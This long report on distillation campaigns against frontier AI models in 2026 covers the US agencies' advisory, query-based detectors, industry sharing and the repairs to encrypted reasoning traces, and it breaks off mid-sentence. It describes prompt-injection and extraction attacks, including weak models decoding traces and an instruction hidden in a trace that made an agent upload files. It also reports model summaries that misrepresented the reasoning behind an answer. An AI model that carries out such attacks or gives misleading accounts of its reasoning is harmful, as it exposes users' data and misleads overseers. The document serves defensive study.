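On 8 September, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They recommend comparing each account's usage with its subscription. A subscription usually costs the same however much the customer uses it, and the agencies accuse Chinese companies of saving money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Such an account may do as much work as a whole business for the price of one person's subscription. The agencies also advise watching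 for new accounts that run at their maximum from the first day, since most customers build up gradually. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory singles out StepFun, another Chinese developer, for spreading its load across pools of employee accounts.

Linking accounts helps providers with detection as well as with closing accounts. The detector described in Liu and colleagues' June 2026 paper examines 1,500 queries at a time, but the average account in the Claude campaigns sent fewer than half that many. A provider that has linked three accounts through a payment card can pool their queries to have enough for the test.

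Identity checks are meant to block fraudulent accounts at sign-up. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often used accounts for education, security research and startups, and it tightened verification for all three. But a reseller can buy a real person's credentials and send requests through home internet connections. CNAS concludes that intermediaries can disguise a customer's identity, location and behaviour, but not the prompts, because the model has to read them.

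### Detecting copying from the queries

Researchers had studied how to detect extraction for years before the campaigns, mostly for image classifiers. Attackers with few images often made more by slightly altering each one, and early detectors looked for signs of these alterations.

PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, tests the distances between an account's queries:

1. For each new picture, the program finds the most similar earlier picture from the same account that received the same label, and records the distance between them.
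2. It collects these distances as the account sends more pictures.
3. It measures how closely they follow a bell curve.
4. It flags the account if the fit is poor.

An honest user's pictures might lie 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7 units from their nearest neighbours, distances that roughly fit a bell curve. An attacker who makes four slightly altered copies of one picture and then starts on another might produce distances of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, which don't fit a bell curve.

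SEAT, from 2021, searches for the altered copies directly. It uses an encoder, a model that turns a picture into a vector, trained to give a picture and a slightly changed version of it nearly the same vector. SEAT counts the pairs of queries from one account whose vectors are closer than a cut-off, and the provider closes the account if it sends too many such pairs.

People who copy language models have plenty of text and needn't alter their own earlier queries. Liu and colleagues ran the original versions of both detectors, PRADA and SEAT, on text, and neither could usefully distinguish attackers from honest users. PRADA flagged slightly more honest users (51.6%) than attackers (49.0%), while SEAT flagged 14.3% of honest users and 15.0% of attackers.

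Both detectors did better once adapted. The researchers gave each one the same text vectors and the same windows of 1,500 queries, set its threshold from honest traffic, and made it flag unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. The last change alone raised SEAT's average detection rate from 33.9% to 78.2%, because copied text can be either more or less varied than honest text. The comparison also included Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far each query lies from the centre of normal traffic.

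| Detector | Honest windows flagged | Detected at 5% attack traffic | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' detector | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance catches somewhat more of the most diluted attacks, but it raises far more false alarms. A provider that tested 10,000 honest windows a day would get about 30 false alarms from the new detector and 1,420 from Mahalanobis distance.

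The program sets the new detector's threshold by scoring many pairs of trusted windows against each other and taking the score that 95% of pairs fall below. It then scores each incoming window against 20 trusted ones and raises an alarm if the average score exceeds the threshold. Averaging makes a chance alarm less likely, which probably explains why the false positive rate was far below the 5% that the threshold implies.

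The fall in detection at low shares follows from the mathematics. The score behaves like a squared distance between two averages. If attackers send a share ρ of the window's queries, they pull the window's average only ρ of the way towards their own traffic, and squaring gives

score of mixed window ≈ ρ² × score of pure attack traffic

When a campaign makes up 5% of traffic, the signal is one four-hundredth of its full strength. Larger windows help because the chance differences between honest windows shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of queries. On five of the test pairings, detection at 5% rose from 1.2% with windows of 100 queries to 74.4% with windows of 1,500. By the same reasoning, a 1% campaign would need windows of about 37,500 queries to stand out as clearly as a 5% campaign does at 1,500. Honest traffic also changes from week to week, and no window size removes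 that variation. This was probably one reason Khilar got many false alarms when using the statistic on real chatbot logs.

Attackers can also choose queries that resemble honest traffic. When Liu and colleagues simulated this with a film-review classifier, detection at 5% fell from 84% to 70%, but the detector still caught every window at 10% and above. The student's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%, because the least conspicuous queries were not the most useful.

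The detector's reliance on trusted past traffic is a more serious weakness. MiniMax sent some of its 13 million exchanges before Anthropic noticed, so a provider's records of normal use may already contain a campaign. When the researchers contaminated 1% of the reference data with attack queries, detection of windows with 5% attack traffic fell from about 60% to 31%. At 5% contamination, the detector flagged 63% of windows with no attack traffic and almost none of those with 5%, which now matched the reference data exactly.

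The attack queries came from four published research attacks, and none of them resembled the agentic coding and tool use that Moonshot and MiniMax mostly wanted. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither tool use nor real production traffic, so we can't infer from their detection rates how well the method would have worked against those campaigns.

### Pooling what each company sees

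Customers can often reach the same model through several companies, as with GPT-5.5, which was available from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. If a campaign divides its requests evenly among three services of similar size, its share of traffic at each falls to a third of what it would be at one, and the detector's signal falls to a ninth. Some legitimate services, such as OpenRouter, also pass requests on to the model the customer chooses, and the model's provider sees only the service's credentials.

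Companies therefore have good reason to share information. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. In some cases, partners who had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms helped it identify the culprits. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, can share such information through it. CNAS regards the forum as a plausible basis for a faster system, but noted in June that xAI, the developer of Grok, was not a member. CNAS also wants the forum to admit routing services such as OpenRouter, which hold the records that connect a request to a customer.

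The obstacles to sharing are partly legal. The US Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but nobody has settled whether that covers routine sharing across an industry. Competitors who exchange information about customers may also worry about antitrust law. In 2014 American regulators advised that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, and CNAS wants the same assurance for distillation. Amazon also promises its cloud customers by contract that it won't pass their prompts and answers to the developers of the models, which may leave Anthropic unable to see a campaign that reaches Claude through Amazon.

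CNAS suggests a compromise modelled on a scheme that internet companies use against terrorist videos. Each member would turn suspicious prompts into hashes, short codes computed from the text, and compare them with other members' hashes. Two companies could then discover that they were receiving the same prompts without showing each other the prompts. But an ordinary hash changes completely when one word changes, and the campaigns sent many variations of their prompts. The members would need codes that stay similar for similar prompts, and such codes reveal more about the text.

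The September advisory also recommends sharing between companies. SecureWorld points out that the advisory doesn't specify who would organise this or what legal protection participants would have.

### The accusations of September 2026

By September the White House had already made the charge in general terms. In a 23 April memo to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

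The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. For most of them, it lists the American models they used and the skills they were after. According to the advisory, Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, into believing it was a MiniMax product.

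The agencies accuse Z.AI of collecting billions of tokens from newer models by mid-2026. If they are right, the copying continued after February's disclosures. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on eight months of investigations, also includes a distillation case involving one of its Fable or Mythos models, the company's most capable.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic describes the kinds of evidence it relied on, including network addresses and request metadata, but it has not published the records. It has good reason not to, since details of how it traced the accounts would help the next campaign avoid the same mistakes. The advisory attributes campaigns to companies and says the Chinese government was "likely" aware of them. SecureWorld notes that the advisory presents no direct evidence of state direction, and treats the awareness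 as an inference.

Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release one of them, GPT-5, until August 2025, and another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out that September. The original R1 came out in January 2025, before any Claude model on the list. The agencies may mean the updated versions that DeepSeek released later, but they don't say so. Moonshot's list of eighteen models includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and run for free. These oddities suggest that the agencies compiled the lists without much checking, though they don't show that the main accusation is false.

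The advisory is also not wholly independent of the earlier reports. SecureWorld's account of it includes MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, but Anthropic had already described that in February, so it doesn't count as a second observation. OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek is stronger support because OpenAI was monitoring a different service.

China's government has rejected the accusations. Its embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. On 9 September the commerce ministry said that the advisory had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The ministry's second point doesn't answer the charge, because the agencies also call distillation legitimate and object instead to the false accounts,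 the evasion of regional restrictions and the breach of the providers' terms.

The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic supports American limits on chip exports to China and used its disclosure to defend them, arguing that copying explains much of the Chinese progress critics cite as proof the limits don't work, and that large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips. The title of OpenAI's letter, as cited by Mahmood (2026) in testimony to the same committee, refers to "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". Both companies compete with the developers they accused. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) observed that Google had cast itself as both victim and hero, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* pointed out that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors,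 artists and publishers over their own training data. All this is a reason for caution about conclusions that go beyond the traffic counts, though it doesn't make the counts themselves wrong.

### How much the accused models owe to distillation

The boldest conclusion is in the advisory, where the agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' work, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much the companies wanted the data, but it is weak evidence of how much the data improved their models.

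CNAS argues that the tokens taken from Claude, even divided among three companies, exceed by orders of magnitude the data used in the supervised fine-tuning of DeepSeek's R1, a stage of training in which a model imitates good answers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that this stage used 6.4 billion tokens. Dividing Lambert's estimate equally gives each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as many.

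But the companies' shares were very unequal. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. If these were of average length, it collected 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data. MiniMax collected 122 to 325 billion, 19 to 51 times as much as that fine-tuning data. So the argument is strong for MiniMax but fails for DeepSeek, at least for the traffic Anthropic detected. DeepSeek may have taken much more from other providers or through accounts that nobody has found.

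A second argument for a large effect is that capable companies in a competitive market would not run such campaigns unless they were worth the money. They probably are, but even a small effect could make them so. At $10 per million tokens, all the traffic Anthropic counted would have cost $1.5 million to $4 million, and resellers charge a fraction of the official price. CNAS estimates that a training run for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so data that improved such a model slightly would be worth a few million.

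The best test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Nobody outside the accused companies has what is needed to do this, and CNAS estimates that it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science tests than on abstract puzzles, which could be because their developers copied the skills that are easiest to copy or because they concentrated on the skills customers pay for.

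There is some direct evidence of a benefit. Epoch AI found that distillation meaningfully improved publicly available models on particular tests. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, has urged Chinese AI companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts", which CNAS interprets as a reference to distillation. The evidence suggests that distillation helped, probably most with coding and reasoning, but it doesn't show how much or support the agencies' claim that the companies' work depends on it.

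The same uncertainty affects the argument about cost. The agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data. At $10 per million tokens, the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would have cost less than $40,000. The agencies' objection must therefore depend on what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data itself, or on much larger campaigns against other providers, and they estimate neither.

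### What detection costs honest customers

Each sign that providers look for also has innocent explanations. A university may pay for hundreds of accounts with one card. A developer who leaves several coding agents running overnight uses far more than most people on the same subscription. A startup can reach its traffic limit on launch day, and a company that processes documents in bulk sends thousands of nearly identical prompts. eSecurity Planet notes that heavy business use can produce some of the same signals as distillation, so high volume alone doesn't prove distillation.

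Monitors are especially likely to flag researchers. Ahmed and colleagues made 5,179 attempts to jailbreak GPT-4.1 to recover a single book, and a monitor would have had good reason to flag them. People who build open models often use distillation too. The Allen Institute for AI used it for its Olmo 3 model, and OpenRouter lets customers restrict their requests to models whose developers permit distillation. Anthropic's tighter checks also affect students, security researchers and small companies, the groups whose accounts fraudsters had imitated.

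The agencies also advise providers to make their answers subtly less useful to suspected copiers without telling them, because a copier who noticed would switch to another account. A customer suspected by mistake may therefore not know to complain, whereas one whose account is closed by mistake finds out. SecureWorld observes that heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting the full service. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when answers have been degraded, but a provider can do that only for researchers it has already recognised.

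## Encrypted reasoning traces and the repairs of 2026

Late in its campaign against Claude, Moonshot tried to reconstruct the model's reasoning traces, according to Anthropic's February report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all hide the full text of these traces from customers but send each customer an encrypted copy. By July 2026, at least two groups, one of academic researchers and one of copiers, were getting the companies' own models to decipher those copies and write them out.

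### Why customers hold text they cannot read

Providers have several reasons to hide a model's reasoning trace. The trace usually contains far more than the answer, including abandoned attempts, intermediate results and details from the user's files, which makes it good training material for a competitor. It may also contain harmful information that the model leaves out of its answer, or show how the model decides what to refuse.

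If a provider deleted each trace once the answer was finished, the model would have to work things out again at every turn of a long task. Keeping the traces of every conversation would take a lot of storage, so providers have customers store them and send them back with each request.

The encryption scrambles the text so that nobody can read it without the provider's key. It also adds a tag, a short code computed from the key and the scrambled text. When the customer sends the trace back, the provider recomputes the tag. If the customer has changed even one character, the two tags differ and the provider can reject the trace.

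The tag proves that the provider produced the trace, but it ties the trace to a particular customer or conversation only if the provider includes those details when computing the tag.

### Traces that worked anywhere

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) tested the three companies' models in early July. Each company appeared to encrypt all its traces with a single key. A customer could move a trace into a different conversation, use somebody else's trace, or give a trace to another of the company's models.

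No other Claude model could read the traces of Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's older models could read only their own traces, but the GPT-5.6 series could read those of every earlier model in the test. Any Gemini model could read the traces of any other Gemini model.

This helped honest customers, who could switch to a cheaper model mid-task without losing the reasoning so far. But it also let attackers bypass the safeguards of the strongest models. Providers had trained those models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, but had trained the small, cheap ones less well to do so. An attacker could therefore take a trace from a strong model and get a small one to copy it out.

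Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 traces of 12,000 tokens each would cost about $720 at the price of a small Claude model, or seven cents a trace. An attacker who used traces that other people had published would not have to query the strong model, so monitoring that model would not detect the attack.

The researchers had no original traces to check their copies against, so they compared the copies' lengths with the number of hidden tokens the API reported charging for. On 120 programming problems, the decoded traces were mostly close to the reported length. This is good evidence that the small model was copying something of the right size, but it can't confirm the wording, and the researchers acknowledge they could not verify every token.

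The same flaw had two other uses. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a harmless answer to a question about car security, but its trace described the weaknesses that thieves exploit. In another, the researchers hid an instruction in an encrypted trace and put the trace into the record of a long research task. When they resumed the task, the model treated the instruction as its own earlier reasoning and uploaded files to an outside server. A user who downloaded that record could not have seen the instruction.

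### Secrets in published logs

Programmers and researchers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents so that others can check or repeat the work. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 of these logs from GitHub and from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and decoded the 315,320 reasoning traces in them. A language model they used to search the decoded text found 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to online services.

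Only 0.3% of the traces contained a leak, but a session has many traces, and 4.9% of sessions contained at least one.

The totals include logs from tests in which an agent books flights or fills in forms for an invented person with a passport number and payment card. The genuine sessions yielded 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys, along with 130 names, 36 postal addresses and 30 personal email addresses.

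The researchers found 704 private items in the traces of genuine sessions. Of these, 640 also appeared in the visible part of the log, where anyone could have read them without decoding anything. The other 64 are more troubling because they appeared only in the encrypted text, where their owners had no way to find them. Some may have come from the model's memory of earlier conversations. In other cases, the user may have deleted a password from the visible text before publishing the log, without knowing that the encrypted text also contained it.

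Asking an agent to remove private details from a session could make things worse, because the model often listed those details in its hidden reasoning first.

The counts depend on how the language model labelled the traces, and they cover only logs that people chose to publish. Panfilov and colleagues assume, but did not measure, that private logs contain more secrets. This is likely, since people are more careful with what they publish.

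### The warning in May

The cryptographer Matthew Green had already told providers in May that encrypted traces worked outside their original conversations. Panfilov and colleagues report that, according to Green, the providers did not accept that this created a security risk, even from replay attacks, in which someone reuses a genuine message in a context its sender did not intend. Green had found the underlying fault, and the July work added a way to decode traces in bulk using weaker models.

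Before publishing, Panfilov and colleagues reported their findings to the model providers, as well as to Hugging Face and Microsoft, which owns GitHub. All the model providers acknowledged the report, and by August the attack no longer worked. The researchers handled the secrets on an isolated system and deleted them after counting them. Deleting a copy of a password doesn't protect the account, because only the owner or the service can change the password. The researchers advise anyone who publishes logs to strip out the encrypted traces first if the agent has handled anything private.

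### OpenAI's account of the July campaign

While the researchers ran their tests, other people were using the same kind of flaw. OpenAI first noticed them on 1 July, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). These users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another, where they had the model write it out. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation, the number of suspicious users had passed 15,000.

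The requests averaged about four per user over the two busiest days, compared with roughly 670 exchanges per account in the campaigns against Claude. A rate limit low enough to block four requests in two days would make the service useless, so OpenAI had to recognise the requests by their content and by the pattern across accounts.

OpenAI has not said how many of the 16,000 requests succeeded. If each had returned a trace of 12,000 tokens, the copiers would have collected 192 million tokens in the two days, or 3% of the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. OpenAI seems to have caught the campaign fairly early, though the figure leaves out the other weeks of July.

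OpenAI stressed in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the operators had not broken its encryption or reached any stored conversations. This is accurate but only mildly reassuring, because the operators could get a model to decipher the encrypted reasoning for them.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but did not say how many of the 15,000 users this covered. It said it was unclear whether all of the activity was connected. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to give more detail "for security reasons". Moonshot had featured in Anthropic's report in February and in the agencies' advisory in September, which makes the charge more plausible but does not prove Moonshot's involvement in July. OpenAI also said that other companies' models had the same flaw,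 which agrees with what Panfilov and colleagues found.

### How much a full trace is worth to a student

Hiding reasoning traces makes sense only if a student model can learn something from them that it can't learn from the visible answers and summaries. Anthropic and OpenAI both tested this in 2026 by training some student models on the traces and others on the visible text.

Anthropic used traces from Claude Opus 4.8. The financial journalist 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that a student model trained on the full traces solved 80.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, while one trained on summarised traces solved 71.8%. The difference of 43 problems is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of problems. Working out how much the second model learned from the summaries would also require its score before training.

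日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's November post, describes the company's more elaborate experiment. A teacher model from the same class as GPT-6 Astra worked through programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of one student model, one on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and the other on the full text. It tested both copies on the cybersecurity tests SEC-bench Pro and ExploitBench, before and after a small amount of reinforcement learning. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known weaknesses in software such as web browsers.

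| Test and conditions | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench, after, with little room to reason | 18.0% | 13.6% |

In the first four rows, the students could use up to about 520,000 tokens per task, by a weighted count. In the last row they had about 16,000, and the student trained on summaries did better than the one trained on full traces, probably because the latter had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. The full traces were therefore most useful to a copier who could use a lot of computing power when running the student.

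On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning raised the score of the student trained on summaries by 29 points, and the student trained on full traces finished 8 points higher. A company that gets only summaries but has good practice tasks of its own can make up much of the difference. These results cover only one student model, and OpenAI says it will repeat the experiment with other students and training methods.

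Copiers can also try to rebuild the traces. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment with 10,000 prompts in which researchers trained a separate model to guess the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 mini from its answers and summaries. A student model trained on the guesses scored 76.0% on a mathematics test, against 68.4% for one trained on answers alone. So even if a provider hides its traces perfectly, copiers can still work from any summaries it publishes.

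### Tying a trace to its conversation

The direct repair is to put the missing facts into the tag. Panfilov and colleagues proposed including the account, the conversation and a hash of everything said so far. In simplified form:

tag = MAC(key; scrambled trace, account, model, hash of the conversation so far)

This sort of tag is called a message authentication code (MAC). When a trace comes back, the provider recomputes the tag using the current account, model and conversation. If any of these has changed, the tags won't match and the provider refuses to decrypt the trace.

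Each of these facts stops something different.

| The tag includes | What this stops | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The account | Strangers decoding a published log | Customers decoding traces of their own |
| The model | Using a weaker model to decode a stronger one's trace | Persuading the stronger model itself |
| The conversation so far | Moving a trace into a conversation written to expose it | Asking for the trace later in the same conversation |

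Anthropic and OpenAI adopted different combinations of repairs. According to 许, Anthropic's "preserved thinking" on Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 prevents API accounts created after 31 August 2026 from editing the earlier part of a conversation. The cutoff exempts established customers, but presumably also any older accounts that resellers hold. Older Claude models can no longer read the traces of newer ones, and only the organisation that made a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 can use the resulting traces.

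GPT-6.2 ties each trace to the conversation history that produced it. If the customer changes an earlier message, OpenAI's system discards all the reasoning after that point and the conversation continues without it. OpenAI also stops its older, less protected models from reading newer traces.

None of this can stop the last kind of attack in the table. The model has to read its earlier reasoning to use it, and someone may get a model to repeat anything it can read. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that encrypted traces can never be more than "semi-hidden".

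They also suggest keeping the traces on the provider's own machines and giving the customer only a random reference number. A published log would then contain no encrypted text to decode. The provider would have to pay for the storage and would still have to check who was using each number and where.

Software has to shorten long conversations to fit the model's limits, a step called compaction. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) described a flaw related to this step that had allowed large-scale copying.

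### Classifiers, tighter limits and charges for blocked requests

Because the model itself may reveal its reasoning trace, both companies also monitor customers' requests and the model's responses. OpenAI trains its models on past attacks to recognise and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning, while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. One classifier checks the customer's input and another checks the output.

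The output check has to cover tool calls as well as the answer. Agents often call tools, for example to search a database or run a program, and the text they send goes to the customer's software. A model could keep its reasoning out of the answer and still include it in that text, so OpenAI's classifier reads the tool calls too.

Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier on its main commercial models. 许 reports a false positive rate below 0.1% and says the system has blocked new methods, including requests for the reasoning in a disguised form.

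Anthropic also lowers usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since 24 September 2026, it has charged for requests that its safeguards block, but only if the safeguard involved has a false positive rate below 0.1%.

The effect of the charge depends on how often attacks succeed. If each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, a copier who pays for every attempt pays on average

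c / p

dollars per trace. Suppose that an attempt costs five cents. At a success rate of 54%, a trace costs nine cents, and 10,000 traces cost about $930. At a success rate of 0.2%, a trace costs $25, and 10,000 cost $250,000. If blocked requests were free, the copier would pay five cents per trace in either case, and the better classifier would cost them only time and accounts. The charge and the classifier each do much more in combination than alone.

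Both companies continue to close groups of linked accounts. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, a rate that rose sharply over the summer. On 20 November it also changed its usage policies to forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning, even on someone else's behalf, and to require businesses to get approval before reselling direct access to its models. The approval requirement is aimed at intermediaries that hide who is sending the requests, but resellers that already use false identities are unlikely to apply.

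### What Anthropic's October figures measure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that, on what the company called early evidence, the new methods had cut the data that copiers harvested by "around 90 to 99 percent". Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) is more exact, reporting that copiers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

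This measurement covers real attackers on a working service, so it is more relevant than a laboratory test. The range is wide, though, with copiers still getting between a hundredth and a tenth of what they used to get. It also counts only reasoning tokens, so a copier who switched to collecting ordinary answers would count as a success for the defence.

The bigger difficulty is that Anthropic can count only the extraction it notices. Suppose it noticed 90% of extraction before the repairs and 45% afterwards, because the remaining copiers were the skilful ones. A measured fall of 95% would then correspond to a true fall of 90%, which is still a large improvement. But if it noticed only 9% afterwards, the true fall would be 50%.

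Anthropic's figure covers its own platform. Claude is also available through other companies' clouds, where Anthropic may see less. Copiers may also move to another developer's models. Anthropic raised that possibility and urged other developers to build similar defences.

### What OpenAI's red-team test measures

OpenAI published its own results on 20 November in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Six AI models played the attacker. Each saw only what an outside customer would see, and each could change its approach in response to the target's replies. OpenAI averaged their success rates:

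| Goal of the attack | GPT-6 Astra with its launch defences | GPT-6.2 Astra with the new defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning behind the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after it had blocked the July campaign and the attack by Panfilov and colleagues had stopped working. More than half of the attacks on earlier reasoning still succeeded against the defences Astra had at launch, so fixing the known flaw had evidently left other attacks possible.

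The two rows show that attacks on earlier reasoning became 270 times less successful, while attacks on current reasoning became 25 times less successful. This difference may be because tying a trace to its history protects reasoning that the customer has already received and sends back, but does little for reasoning that the model is still producing, which training and classifiers have to protect. However, OpenAI changed the model and all the defences between the two tests, so the results don't show how much any one repair achieved. OpenAI has since begun to apply some of the new defences to GPT-6 Astra, and testing that model again would separate the effect of the defences from that of the model change.

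The 0.2% success rate is an average over six attackers, so one of them may have succeeded more often. If all six made the same number of attempts and only one ever succeeded, that attacker's rate was 1.2%. Anyone who learned its method could repeat it.

Low success rates also limit what a large campaign can collect. If each of the 16,000 requests of 24 and 25 July had had a 54% chance of success, the copiers would have got 8,640 traces. At 0.9% they would have got 144, and at 0.2% only 32. The comparison is rough, because an attack in OpenAI's test could involve several messages. Still, it suggests that a campaign of that size would now collect almost nothing useful, and that matching the earlier yield would take about 60 to 270 times as many attempts, which would be far easier to notice.

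The attackers in the test were AI models, and a skilled human team with months to work may find something the models missed. OpenAI advises other developers to record every successful attack and retry them all whenever they change a defence. Retrying old attacks catches flaws that return, a common problem in software, but it can't find new ones.

日本時事新聞 points out that OpenAI did not say how many legitimate requests the new defences block. A system could reach 0.2% by refusing nearly every request that mentions reasoning, and without a false positive rate, readers can't tell how close GPT-6.2 Astra comes to doing this. Anthropic gave a false positive rate but measured success differently, so the two companies' results can't be ranked.

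### Costs for customers who did nothing wrong

Many programs edit conversations for good reasons. They replace old messages with a summary to save money, shorten long tool outputs, or change the instructions halfway through. With GPT-6.2, each of these edits discards all reasoning after the edited point. The model may then have to think again, which takes more time and tokens and can make the answer worse.

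Suppose that an agent has taken 40 steps, with 1,500 hidden tokens of reasoning at each, and its software shortens the output of step 10. The system then discards the 45,000 tokens of reasoning from the next 30 steps, which would cost 45 cents to regenerate at $10 per million tokens. That is a small cost once, but it recurs if the software trims the history at every step. OpenAI recommends that developers add to a conversation without rewriting it and that they use its compaction feature, which keeps the later reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that some developers had to change their software.

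These problems fall mainly on developers, who can fix them once, but wrongful blocks continue. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a company that sends a million requests a month could have up to 1,000 of them blocked, and Anthropic would charge for the blocked requests. An agent makes many requests in a single task, so if blocks were random and occurred at the full 0.1% rate, an agent that made 200 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one block. In practice, blocks probably fall more heavily on customers whose requests look most like extraction, such as teachers who want worked solutions or engineers investigating why an agent went wrong.

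The defences cost the providers money too. Anthropic said it had given up a meaningful amount of revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic from copiers. At $10 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $10 million. Anthropic observed that copiers are paying customers, which gives providers an incentive to do nothing.

### Losing sight of why an agent acted

Better classifiers would not remove the objection that customers may need to read the reasoning. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that users pay for these tokens and need them to follow what an autonomous agent is doing. O'Shei concedes that a trace isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, and a user who notices in time can stop the agent before it deletes something.

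Providers offer summaries in place of the traces. Panfilov and colleagues compared some of these with the traces they had decoded and found many that misrepresented the reasoning. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 recognised a mathematics competition problem and stated the answer at the start of its trace, before working anything out. The summary described an orderly attempt to solve the problem with geometry. A customer who read only the summary would have thought the model had derived an answer it had actually remembered. The researchers came across such cases while looking for something else and give no rate, so it isn't clear how common they are.

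Full access to the reasoning traces would not always help, because some of the decoded GPT traces were so compressed and broken that a human could barely follow them.

There are also reasons to keep traces private that have nothing to do with competition. A model whose reasoning is hidden can think through why a request is harmful and still give a safe answer. If customers saw every trace, providers would be under pressure to train models to keep their reasoning presentable, which would make the traces less useful as evidence of what a model was really doing. Providers can still monitor their models by reading the private traces, but customers whose files are at risk then have to rely on the company selling the agent to oversee it.

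Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers might eventually stop encrypting the traces of older models, so that many more people could study them. The models would have to be quite old, because a model's traces can still be useful for training a competitor after its successor is released. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5.5 when it published its October comparison, in which a student trained on the traces of Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the software problems.

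## Altering answers to make copying less useful

Encryption and classifiers can keep a reasoning trace from a copier, but the copier can still train on every visible answer. For this reason, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised AI firms in September to "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers without telling them. According to Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, the advice covers "high-confidence" malicious requests, but the advisory's opening summary uses the looser word "suspected". The difference matters because, in the earlier example, 300 of the 350 flagged accounts belonged to honest customers.

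The provider wants an answer that serves a reader as well as before, but teaches a student model less or leaves a mark in it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, express the first aim as two conditions:

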